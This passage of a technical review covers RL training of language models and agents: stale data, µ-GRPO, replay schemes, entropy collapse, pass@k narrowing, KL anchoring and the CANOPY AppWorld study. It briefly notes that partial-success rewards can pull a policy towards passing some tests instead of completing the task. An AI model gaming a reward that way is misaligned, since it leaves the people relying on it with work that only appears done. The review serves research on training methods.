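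Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether bootstrapping caused the passive agent's failure. Bootstrapping trains an estimate towards a target that includes the agent's other estimates, so an error can spread. When they gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to its partner, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but isn't its source. The gap between the two agents narrowed when the active agent took more random actions, because the data then covered more of the alternatives. More training on the same data widened the gap, which rules out too little training as the cause.

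In another version of the experiment, the team trained one agent, copied it, froze the original and trained the copy on data the original generated. The data were perfectly on-policy at first, but the copy's performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. As the copy trained, its estimates for rarely tried actions changed, its behaviour moved away from the frozen agent's, and the data contained nothing to correct it.

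When the passive agent generated 10–20% of its training data itself, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. So old data are risky partly because they cannot show the current policy's new mistakes. The failure may take a different form in language models, because GRPO does not choose actions by comparing value estimates, a method in which one wrong estimate can reverse a decision.

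### One batch of attempts for 1,024 updates

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, find that reinforcement learning for language models is dominated by PPO and GRPO and has left many established methods for learning from off-policy data largely unexplored. In standard GRPO, the model generates a batch of attempts, is updated on that batch a few times, often four, and then generates a new one. Tian, Xie and Wei tested the limits of this reuse by making 1,024 updates per batch.

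In each stage of their procedure, the current policy answers 32,768 mathematics problems eight times each, and the system stores the probability of every token. Training then makes 1,024 updates, each on the attempts at a different 32 of these problems, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Four stages give 4,096 updates from four batches, whereas standard GRPO would generate 1,024 batches for the same number of updates. Each attempt is used in at most one update, so the experiment increases the age of the data without increasing reuse.

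With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training stayed stable but accuracy levelled off early. As the policy moved away from the version that had generated the data, more and more tokens fell outside the range and stopped contributing to training. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first, so the old attempts still contained useful information, but it collapsed partway through training.

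Before the collapse, the ratios of tokens in below-average attempts fell sharply. GRPO lowers the probability of such tokens, and a lower limit of zero never stops it. Tian and colleagues gave the name trigger to any token in a below-average attempt whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001. They then repeated the training, leaving out different tokens of the attempts that contained a trigger:

- Leaving out nothing: training collapsed.
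- Leaving out only the triggers: training collapsed.
- Leaving out the other tokens after the first trigger: training stayed stable.
- Leaving out the whole attempt: training stayed stable.

The damage thus came from tokens that follow a trigger and have unremarkable ratios of their own. Suppose the old policy began 10% of its solutions with a guess, and training has reduced this to 0.0005%. The ratio for that opening is 0.00005. The later tokens may have ratios near 1, because both versions would continue a guess in much the same way. GRPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of these later tokens at nearly full strength, although the current policy reaches them 20,000 times less often than the old one did. A full correction would also multiply the weight of token t by the ratio of everything before it,

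R_{t−1} = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_{t−1},

which would make it negligible here. Without that factor, training spends its updates on text the policy has abandoned, and those updates change weights that the policy needs for the text it still writes.

The resulting method, µ-GRPO, keeps the wide clipping range but ignores all of any below-average attempt that contains a trigger. This removed 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five sets of mathematics problems and total training time.

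| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates | µ-GRPO, 1,024 updates | Hours, GRPO with 4 updates | Hours, µ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

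µ-GRPO recovers most or all of what ordinary GRPO loses with old data. Its lead over standard GRPO is less convincing, because the lead is below one point on three of the models and the team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same tests. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, µ-GRPO scored 2.1 points lower than standard GRPO but took less than half the time. M2PO, a rival method that leaves out tokens with highly variable ratios, reached 50.1% on that model with equally old data, so the age of the data did not make µ-GRPO's loss there unavoidable.

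Even with this protection, accuracy fell when the team kept the 4,096 updates but used fewer than four batches. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.3% with eight batches, 48.0% with four, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. The masking tests also used only this model, so there is less evidence for the diagnosis of the collapse than for the overall results.

### Ways of limiting old data

µ-GRPO uses each attempt once. Replay uses attempts again, so it must also decide which old ones to draw. Ma and colleagues started from prioritised replay, which draws some records more often than others, and gave attempts with large rewards or penalties a high priority. An attempt keeps that priority as the policy moves on, so old attempts can dominate training long after they have stopped being useful. Their method, FreshPER, makes the priority fade with age:

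priority = (|R| + a small constant) · exp(−Δ/τ).

Here R is the reward, Δ is the age in updates, and τ is a constant that sets how fast the priority decays. At the default τ of 500, the priority halves about every 350 updates. The exponential form comes from the bound on effective sample size and the added assumption that KL divergence grows in proportion to age. Ma and colleagues describe this as a heuristic.

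On questions that required searching for information, a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 50.8% with fresh data only, 33.6% with prioritised replay and 74.2% with FreshPER. In an easier version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with scores from −1 to 3, a much smaller model peaked at 0.49, −0.91 and 2.30, in the same order. The gain on competition mathematics was smaller, from 20.5% with fresh data to 24.2% with FreshPER. The replay runs made two extra updates for each round of fresh data, so some of FreshPER's advantage over fresh data may come from the additional training. Comparing the two kinds of replay gives better evidence of the decay's effect.

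The best rate of decay depended on the task. In Sokoban, raising τ from 500 to 1,000 lowered the peak from 2.30 to 1.50, and at 1,500 the agent did as badly as with no decay. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice, 1,000 was the best of the three values and 500 the worst. This difference would make sense if policies change at different speeds on different tasks, which a rule based on age alone doesn't account for.

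A hard age limit is simpler. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) delete every attempt older than ten training steps, each of which begins by generating fresh attempts. Every training batch contains all the usable fresh attempts plus half as many old ones, and old attempts with a large positive or negative advantage are the most likely to be reused. Rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones have such advantages.

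With replay, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 11.2% to 11.8% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 15.9% to 16.5% at 1.7 billion and from 27.8% to 29.4% at 4 billion. The last gain, 1.7 points, is smaller than the standard deviation across the method's three runs, which was 2.3 points. Replay also lets the model train on more text per step. When both methods used equal computation for training, the lead at 4 billion parameters was 0.75 points on the four hardest tests. A single run at 8 billion showed no gain.

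The team's separate tests of the age limit and of the fresh data used one run per setting, so small differences mean little. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 16.5% with a limit of one step, 16.6% with ten and 15.3% with sixty, compared with 15.8% without replay. The share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts varied more, at 29.6%, 32.4% and 26.7% for the same three limits. A one-step limit leaves little old data to choose from, and a sixty-step limit lets in data that harm training.

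Keeping the fresh attempts in every batch mattered most for the largest of the three models, which had 4 billion parameters. Yoo and colleagues compared their rule with one that drew the whole batch from a single pool of fresh and old attempts, so old attempts could displace fresh ones. On the largest model, the pooled version scored 23.5%, below the 26.7% of GRPO without replay, even though no attempt was more than ten steps old. This agrees with the Atari finding that an agent needs some data from its own current behaviour.

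Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, measure the distance directly. Before reusing a stored group of attempts, their method computes the current probability of every stored token and averages the squared log ratios:

D = (1/T) Σ_t [ log π(a_t|s_t) − log β(a_t|s_t) ]²,

where T is the number of tokens in the group. The method rejects the group if D exceeds a threshold. Park and Chang call this quantity Policy Drift, but it measures any gap between the two policies, wanted or not. Squaring prevents rises and falls in probability from cancelling out. It also makes the measure sensitive to concentrated changes. If all of 1,000 tokens become 0.5% less likely, D is about 0.000025. If a single token becomes 10,000 times less likely and the others stay the same, D is about 0.085, more than 3,000 times as large. The second case is the kind of change that preceded the collapse in the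 µ-GRPO experiments.

Among the groups that pass, the method gives priority to those with the most headroom, meaning their good tokens could still become more likely and their bad tokens less likely. Computing the probabilities of stored text is much faster than generating new text, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

In these measurements, age predicted distance imperfectly. Older groups failed the check more often, but the ages of accepted and rejected groups overlapped considerably, and the check rejected even some of the youngest groups. Of the groups that the method reused, 44% were at least three steps old. An age limit would have admitted some unsuitable recent data, and a strict one would also have discarded suitable older data.

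Whether the better selection produces a better model is less clear. Park and Chang report that their method averaged 35.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 33.6% without replay and 31.2% with simple replay of the most recent groups. However, the five scores they list for simple replay average about 35.5%, not 31.2%, so the mathematics results do not establish an advantage over simple replay. On seven sets of questions that required searching, their method averaged 35.8% and simple replay 35.5%, a difference Park and Chang consider within noise. Both were well above the 32.0% for training without replay. When the methods were compared using a larger model, the distance check scored 2.2 points higher, but each method was run only once.

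### How much delay asynchronous training tolerates

Developers also train on old data to keep their hardware busy. In synchronous training, the model stops learning while it generates a batch, and processors that finish early sit idle until the longest attempts are done. Asynchronous training runs generation and learning at the same time on separate processors, so the learner trains on attempts from an older version of the policy.

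*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation can take around 80% of training time and that processors in its measurements sat idle for up to 60% of a training step. Many asynchronous systems nevertheless let the generating policy fall only one version behind the learning policy. This keeps the data fresh, but much of the waiting remains because a single long attempt can still hold up the learner. Allowing a longer delay reduces the waiting further, but the savings soon shrink, and the growing mismatch between the two policies can make training unstable.

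ReFlow, a system built by Tian, Su and colleagues, replays selected recent attempts when fresh ones are scarce, so the learner doesn't have to wait to fill its batch. Selection is necessary because reusing a fixed share of the previous step's attempts slowed learning in a 4-billion-parameter model and lowered its final score. ReFlow also adjusts the mixture of fresh, delayed and replayed attempts as training proceeds. On clusters of up to 128 processors, it processed training data up to 2.06 times as fast as existing systems and produced models of similar or better quality.

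Much longer delays have worked in a smaller test. Tian, Xie and Wei ran µ-GRPO asynchronously, training on attempts up to 1,024 updates old. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 47.7% accuracy in 17.4 hours, compared with 47.9% in 22.3 hours for GRPO with a maximum delay of four updates. The learner spent 0.6% of its time waiting for data, down from 24.2%. The test used four processors and mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether the same delay would work for a larger model or an agent with long trajectories.

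## How filtering and retraining change what the agent does

Training changes a policy even when every attempt in the data is fresh, because the filter keeps some kinds of attempt more often than others. A short formula describes how an agent that imitates only its successes changes from one round to the next.

### The reweighting rule

Let s(a) be the success rate of action a, which can be a single move or a whole way of approaching a task. If π_k makes many attempts, a fraction π_k(a) of them use action a, and a fraction π_k(a)·s(a) use it and succeed. The filter keeps only the successes, and imitation reproduces their proportions, so

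π_{k+1}(a) = π_k(a) · s(a) / s̄_k,

where s̄_k = Σ_b π_k(b)·s(b) is the average success rate of π_k. An action becomes more common if it succeeds more often than this average, and rarer if it succeeds less often. Over k rounds, this gives

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) · s(a)^k,

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose an agent repairs faulty programs in one of three ways. It guesses a fix from the bug report in 70% of attempts, reads the error log first in 25%, and reproduces the bug before fixing it in 5%. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, reading the log 50%, and reproducing the bug 90%. In the first round, the products of share and success rate, π_0(a)·s(a), are 0.14, 0.125 and 0.045. Dividing each by their sum, 0.31, gives the new shares. The table continues the calculation, in rounded percentages, for a loop that replaces its data each round and for one that accumulates equal numbers of successes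 from every round.

| Policy | Guess | Read the log | Reproduce the bug | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 25 | 5 | 31 |
| After 1 round | 45 | 40 | 15 | 42 |
| After 2 rounds, replacing | 21 | 48 | 31 | 56 |
| After 3 rounds, replacing | 8 | 43 | 50 | 68 |
| After 2 rounds, accumulating | 33 | 44 | 23 | 49 |
| After 3 rounds, accumulating | 27 | 44 | 29 | 54 |

With replacing, the share of attempts that read the log rises to 48% and then falls. Reading the log works half the time, which at first beats the average success rate. By the third round the average has reached 56%, so the share that read the log starts to fall.

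Accumulating data across rounds slows the shift, because half the data for the second round comes from π_0, whose actions were mostly guesses, and each later round's new data makes up a smaller share of the total. The agent therefore takes longer to abandon a method, whether it is a poor one or a good one that failed by chance.

The rule also gives the size of the improvement when the loop replaces its data:

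s̄_{k+1} = s̄_k + Var_k(s) / s̄_k,

where Var_k(s) is the variance of the success rate across the attempts of π_k. In the first round the variance is 0.035, so the average rises by 0.035/0.31, or 11 percentage points. If the policy uses only one method, the variance is zero and filtering improves nothing, even if the method usually fails. The loop thus depends on variety in the agent's behaviour, and its own operation tends to use that variety up.

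### Losing a method by chance

The formula assumes unlimited attempts. Suppose the agent makes only 20 in the first round. The chance that a given attempt reproduces the bug and succeeds is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, so the chance that none of the 20 does is 0.955^20, or about 40%. If none does, the data contain no example of the best method, and a policy that imitates them exactly never uses it again. Training a neural network rarely reduces a probability to exactly zero, but it can make the method so rare that the agent never tries it in later rounds. With 100 attempts, the risk of having no example from the first round falls to 1%.

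Better methods at least have selection on their side once the agent has sampled them. If all the methods succeed equally often, like the trips to the two wells in the earlier example, chance alone decides which survive. Let V be the probability that two independent attempts use different methods. If each round replaces the data with N new successes, then on average

V_{k+1} = (1 − 1/N) · V_k.

With 20 successes per round, the variety of methods halves about every 14 rounds, and with 1,000 it halves about every 690. Eventually only one method remains, and each method's chance of being that one equals its starting share. A method that starts at 5% therefore disappears 19 times out of 20, even though it works as well as the one that remains.

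### When the best action becomes rarer as reward rises

Reinforcement learning can also make a good action rarer when no bad luck is involved. A network computes probabilities from raw scores called logits, and adding x to an action's logit multiplies its weight by e^x. In the basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, and with one adjustable logit z(a) per action, a training step of size α changes the logits by

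Δz(a) = α · π(a) · (s(a) − s̄).

The factor π(a) appears because a policy learns most about the actions it takes most often. Suppose an agent uses a good method 85% of the time with 80% success, a better one 5% of the time with 90% success, and a useless one 10% of the time. Its average success is 72.5%. With α = 1, the good method's logit rises by 0.064 and the better method's by 0.009. The average improves to 73.4%, but the better method's share falls from 5% to 4.8%. Imitating successes would have raised that share to 6.2%.

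Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this effect can become extreme. They measure a model's coverage by how many answers it must generate, on average, to produce an optimal one. In their constructed example, the starting model needs at most six. REINFORCE then makes the optimal answer exponentially rare while the average reward rises at every step. The model now gets almost no signal from that answer, and reward plateaus for exponentially many steps before training recovers. The proof uses exact averages instead of samples and gives each answer its own logit, so neither sampling noise nor interference between answers causes the collapse. It does not establish how often this happens in ordinary training.

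### New actions lead to new situations

When the agent's actions change, the situations it meets also change. If the bug-fixing agent reproduces bugs more often, it will more often face a test environment that fails to start. Its earlier versions rarely encountered this, so its old data contain little about how to handle it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this problem for agents that imitate an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, and in situations the expert visits, the agent errs with probability ε. Its first error may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may err at every remaining step. An error at step t can then cost up to T − t + 1, and adding up the steps gives a cost that grows with the square of the task's length:

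J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here J is the expected total cost, π is the agent and π* is the expert. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost can be as high as 10.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the agent act, sometimes mixed with the expert, and has the expert label the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent then trains on all the labelled data so far and acts again. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) notes, most reinforcement learning instead tries to fit only fresh data. After enough rounds, the bound for the best of the resulting policies is

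J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1),

where ε is now the error on situations that the agent itself reached, u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and O(1) does not grow with T. If u is 2 and the error rate is again 0.1%, the part that grows with length is 0.2 instead of 10. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier approaches.

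Like DAgger, a self-training loop collects data in the situations its own policy reaches, but it has no expert to show the right action there. A success filter partly makes up for this by keeping attempts in which the agent made a mistake and recovered. However, it discards every attempt in which the agent never recovered, so the next version learns nothing about the situations where it most needs help. Training on failures as well makes the actions that led to those situations less likely, but still does not provide the right ones.

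### Why entropy usually falls

Entropy, H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. In the bug-fixing example with replacing, entropy rises from 0.75 to 1.05 after two rounds because the most common method was also the worst. It then falls to 0.91 after three rounds and 0.07 after ten, by which time 99% of attempts reproduce the bug.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain both directions with one formula. Raising the logit of an action changes entropy by an amount that depends on whether the action was already likely. For a small update, summing over the actions gives

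ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) ),

where the covariance is taken under the current policy. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step and inserts the policy-gradient update, which gives

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a)·A(a) ),

where η is the step size and A(a) is the action's advantage over the average. Entropy falls if likely actions tend to have high advantages and rises if unlikely ones do. A pretrained language model usually gives the most probability to tokens that are in fact good choices. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

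The fall comes early. In runs on eleven models from four families with no KL penalty, Cui and colleagues found that entropy had dropped by 73% after 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and that the models had already made 76% of their eventual gains. A curve of the form

R = −a·e^H + b

fitted the relation between entropy H and test performance R, with constants a and b estimated from the runs. At zero entropy the curve reaches a ceiling of b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the point where the model has no entropy left to trade for performance.

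To slow the decline in entropy, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrict training on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov excludes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. This shows that entropy doesn't have to fall to near zero and that slowing its decline can help.

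Higher entropy is not always better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy zigzagged. In other runs, low entropy was productive because the model had become reliably good at its tasks. Clip-Cov also slowed some collapses without preventing them. The practical advice is to read entropy together with performance on separate test problems. Entropy is also worth watching because *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse went together with poorer calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well.

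### Entropy that erupts and subsides

In agents that use tools over many steps, entropy may rise again after its initial fall. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop and questions that required searching. They observed repeated three-phase cycles.

Entropy falls at first because the agent learns to write valid tool calls, which concentrates its probability on correctly formatted attempts. This initial fall was much shorter or absent in models that had already practised the format before reinforcement learning.

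Next comes the eruption, in which entropy rises sharply. Li and colleagues attribute it to interference between similar attempts. Two shopping attempts may use the same search and open the same page, and differ only in the size of shoe they choose. Training that makes the failed attempt less likely can then also reduce the probability of the successful one. If g_i is the direction in which to change the weights to make attempt i more likely, the average log-probability of a group of G attempts changes at a rate proportional to

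Σ_j A_j c_j, where c_j = (1/G) Σ_i ⟨g_i, g_j⟩.

The term c_j measures how strongly an update on attempt j affects the whole group. The advantages A_j sum to zero, so if every attempt had the same c_j, the effects would cancel. If the failures have larger c_j than the successes, the whole group becomes less likely. Valid attempts were the most probable after the first phase, so lowering their probability flattens the distribution and raises entropy.

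The flatter policy produces more varied attempts, which interfere less with each other. Training can then make the successful ones more likely, and entropy falls. As the attempts become similar again, the conditions for another sharp rise in entropy return.

The measurements fit this account. Before an eruption on WebShop, failed attempts had larger values of c_j than successful ones, and afterwards the difference had largely disappeared. This change does not prove the cause, so the team also tried to reduce the interference directly. Their method, SEAL, adds a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether each token belongs to a correct attempt. Training the network to make this prediction easier separates the representations of successes and failures. Li and colleagues tested SEAL with four models and two learning algorithms, and it improved average success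 in all eight comparisons on each of ALFWorld and WebShop. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, success rose from 81.0% to 83.8% on ALFWorld and from 77.0% to 80.1% on WebShop. A 1-billion-parameter model whose WebShop training had collapsed to 0% reached 79.7% with SEAL. These gains support the explanation but do not prove it, because an extra training signal about correctness might help in other ways too.

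During eruptions, while entropy was high, agents more often repeated sentences or selected product attributes that did not appear on the page. If such an attempt still earned the reward, training reinforced the bad habit along with the good actions, and the habit often remained after entropy had subsided. The reweighting rule predicts this because a habit that doesn't lower the success rate gets the same weight as its absence, so filtering on success does not tend to remove it.

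### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

A narrower policy can score better with one attempt per problem and worse with many. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average success on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A. Developers who need one good answer would prefer the trained model. Losing B matters more in a training loop, because the next round would need occasional successes on B as training data.

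*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

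Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics set and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. Lower entropy explains only part of the result, because the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k after the team made its sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy.

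Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones. The evidence for narrowing is stronger than the evidence that nothing new appears. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. To show that the solutions themselves were not new, the team measured the probability that the base model assigned to them, but only for two problems. Their experiments were also limited to models of at most 32 billion parameters and training recipes of early 2025.

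Filtering alone need not cause narrowing. The reweighting rule applies to each problem separately, and in the example it would raise the success rate on both A and B. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise argues that in reinforcement learning, if training on one question did not affect the others, a trained model should never solve fewer questions than its base model given equal sampling. In experiments on an 8-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained models eventually did solve fewer, even on the training questions. One possible cause is that small groups of attempts often contain no success on a hard problem. Another is that all problems share the same weights, so training on easy ones can change the behaviour on hard ones.

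Other results suggest that the narrowing depends on how developers train. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the company's earlier ProRL project expanded what its models could solve by continuing reinforcement learning for much longer. Progress stalled or reversed after thousands of updates, so the team had the models make more attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues had also raised the number of attempts, from 8 to 32, which slightly improved pass@k but left it below the base model's.

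Rewarding variety can help. *ExTra* (2026) adds a reward for novel attempts, which avoided the entropy collapse seen with plain GRPO. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average pass@1 from 57.9% to 58.9% and pass@16 from 77.2% to 79.8%. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) trains models to revise their own earlier solutions, sometimes instructing them to improve a solution by taking a substantially different approach. It also gives unusual solutions in a group more weight in training. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms that ordinary GRPO lowers pass@k at large k, and reports that adding a term to encourage diversity restored pass@k to the base model's level or higher. The loss does occur with common training recipes, but these experiments give no reason to regard it as a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

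### How a KL penalty anchors the policy

Developers often try to prevent unwanted shifts with a penalty on distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually the base model. Training then maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression is

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · e^{r(a)/β}.

In the bug-fixing example, if each method's reward is its success rate, the best policy under a strong penalty (β = 0.5) guesses 52% of the time, reads the log 34% and reproduces the bug 15%. Under a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the shares are 1%, 8% and 91%. Once the policy reaches these shares, further training does not change it, whereas repeatedly imitating successes would keep shifting it until only one method remained.

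The penalty also counteracts random shifts between methods that earn the same reward. If two methods earn the same reward, the exponential factor is equal for both, so the best policy uses them in the same ratio as the reference policy. When a small sample happens to favour one, the penalty pushes the policy back towards that ratio.

However, a strong penalty for moving away from the fixed reference keeps the policy near a base model that may be poor at the task, while a weak one allows large harmful shifts before it has much effect. Huang and colleagues prove that adding the penalty to REINFORCE does not prevent the collapse in their example, because any penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy is too weak to stop it.

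They recommend a strong penalty and periodic resets, which make the current policy the new reference. If training solves each stage exactly, the policy after t stages is

π_t(a) ∝ π_0(a) · e^{t·r(a)/β}.

This resembles the rule for imitating successes, with e^{r(a)/β} in place of s(a). Five stages at β = 0.5 give the same 1%, 8% and 91% as a single stage at β = 0.1, but each stage is smaller and easier. Huang and colleagues show that if every stage comes close enough to its target, then for most tasks each policy produces optimal answers at least half as often as the base model did. Their full guarantees about training time apply to a simplified network that keeps its features fixed and adjusts only the weights on top of them.

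*Scaling Up RL* (2025) had already used resets for practical reasons. In one long run, scores on programming problems suddenly dropped, and in other cases progress stopped while the policy's distance from the reference jumped. Resetting the reference and the optimiser's state restored stability and allowed further progress. Resets weaken protection against drift, however, because each new reference includes whatever preferences the policy has acquired by chance.

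Two studies that used fixed references do not support the idea that a KL penalty reliably preserves the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* found that GRPO fell short at large k both without a penalty and with a coefficient of 0.01.

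### CANOPY: more attempts and less drift

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a clearer benefit from an anchor. They studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, often over dozens of turns. They had only 90 training tasks, so the agent practised the same ones repeatedly. Their training method, CANOPY, combines large groups of attempts with several measures against policy drift, their term for the sampling distribution moving away from the one an update assumes. The term covers both unwanted shifts and the gap between the behaviour policy and the current policy.

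GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and the same holds if every attempt succeeds. For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the probability of an informative group, with at least one of each, is

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance that a group is informative, meaning it contains both successes and failures, is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Larger groups also make the signal less erratic. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of n an advantage of √(n − 1), so one lucky attempt dominates the update. Of the informative groups, 83% contain only one success with eight attempts, compared with 40% with 32. Informative groups become rare again late in training. Once the agent succeeds 99% of the time, even a group of 32 is informative only about 28% of the time.

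Pu and colleagues therefore used 32 attempts per task and kept the hardest tasks, which earlier work had dropped as harmful. They name four causes of drift and pair each with a remedy:

- Repeated training on the same tasks narrows an unanchored policy. CANOPY adds a light KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001 and the base model as a fixed reference.
- If several updates use the same batch, the later ones learn from attempts by an older policy. CANOPY makes one update per batch.
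- Averaging the loss within each attempt first gives tokens in long attempts less weight, which favours short attempts over long ones that recover from errors. CANOPY averages over all the agent's tokens together.
- Rewards for partial success can pull the policy towards passing some tests instead of completing the task. CANOPY rewards only attempts that pass every test.

To measure the effect of each part, the team retrained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, changing one setting at a time. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over four evaluation runs, and the policy's entropy at the end of training.

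| Version | Tasks completed | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5 | 0.217 |
| Partial-success rewards | 77.7 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt | 74.1 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per task | 63.1 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | 0.036 |

The run without the KL penalty did about as well as the full method for the first half of training. After about 70 of the 90 updates, its entropy collapsed and its score on separate development tasks levelled off at 81.6%, while the run with the penalty reached 87.3%. This doesn't directly contradict the finding of Yue and colleagues, who used a stronger penalty and measured success over 128 attempts on mathematics problems. CANOPY measured average success on new AppWorld tasks, after the agent had practised the same 90 training tasks at every update. The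 penalty could plausibly help more when the same few tasks keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

Entropy does not fully predict the scores in the table. The run with eight attempts per task kept more entropy than three runs that scored higher, and the scores of the two runs with the lowest entropy differ by ten points. Pu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

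The two largest losses have several possible causes. The run with eight attempts per task trained on a quarter as much data as the full method. Splitting each batch into two updates doubled the number of updates, made each one noisier, and left half the data one update old. The old data are probably not the main cause, since clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens and µ-GRPO remained stable with far older data. Pu and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data's age.

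Reliable software mattered about as much as the learning method. Before the team fixed faults in the simulated environment, similar runs levelled off near 47%, and comparable recipes later reached 73–74%. Without the fixes, the environment could count a server crash as the agent's failure, and training would discourage correct actions.

With more turns allowed at test time, the trained model completed 83.2% of tasks on average, compared with 32.4% for the base model under the same limits. The base model reached 58.9% even when the best of four attempts on each task was counted. The trained model's entry on the public leaderboard, with one attempt per task, scored 86.9%. Similar training on software repair raised average success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, from 31.3% to 47.9%. This was also higher than the base model's best-of-four score of 43.8%.

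Pu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the model abilities that repeated sampling from the base model cannot reach, but four attempts are too few to establish this. The base model's score on AppWorld rose by more than 26 points between one attempt and four, and Yue and colleagues found that base models often overtook trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts. A comparison at tens or hundreds of attempts would show whether CANOPY enabled the model to solve new tasks or made rare solutions reliable.

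## Recycling all output: replacing old data or accumulating it

A filter or a reward steers each round of training. A model that instead trains on everything it produces changes only through errors in copying itself, and these can build up. The resulting loss of variety and accuracy over repeated rounds is usually called model collapse, though Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, notes that at least eight definitions are in use. Two of them are shrinking variety and error that grows without limit, and the same loop can meet one definition without meeting the other.

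The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the warning to agents, calling collapse the defining risk of training them on synthetic data. But most of the theory concerns models that imitate their own samples, without an environment or a judge. How far the warning applies to an agent depends on which of the theory's assumptions hold in its training loop.

### Why copying loses variety

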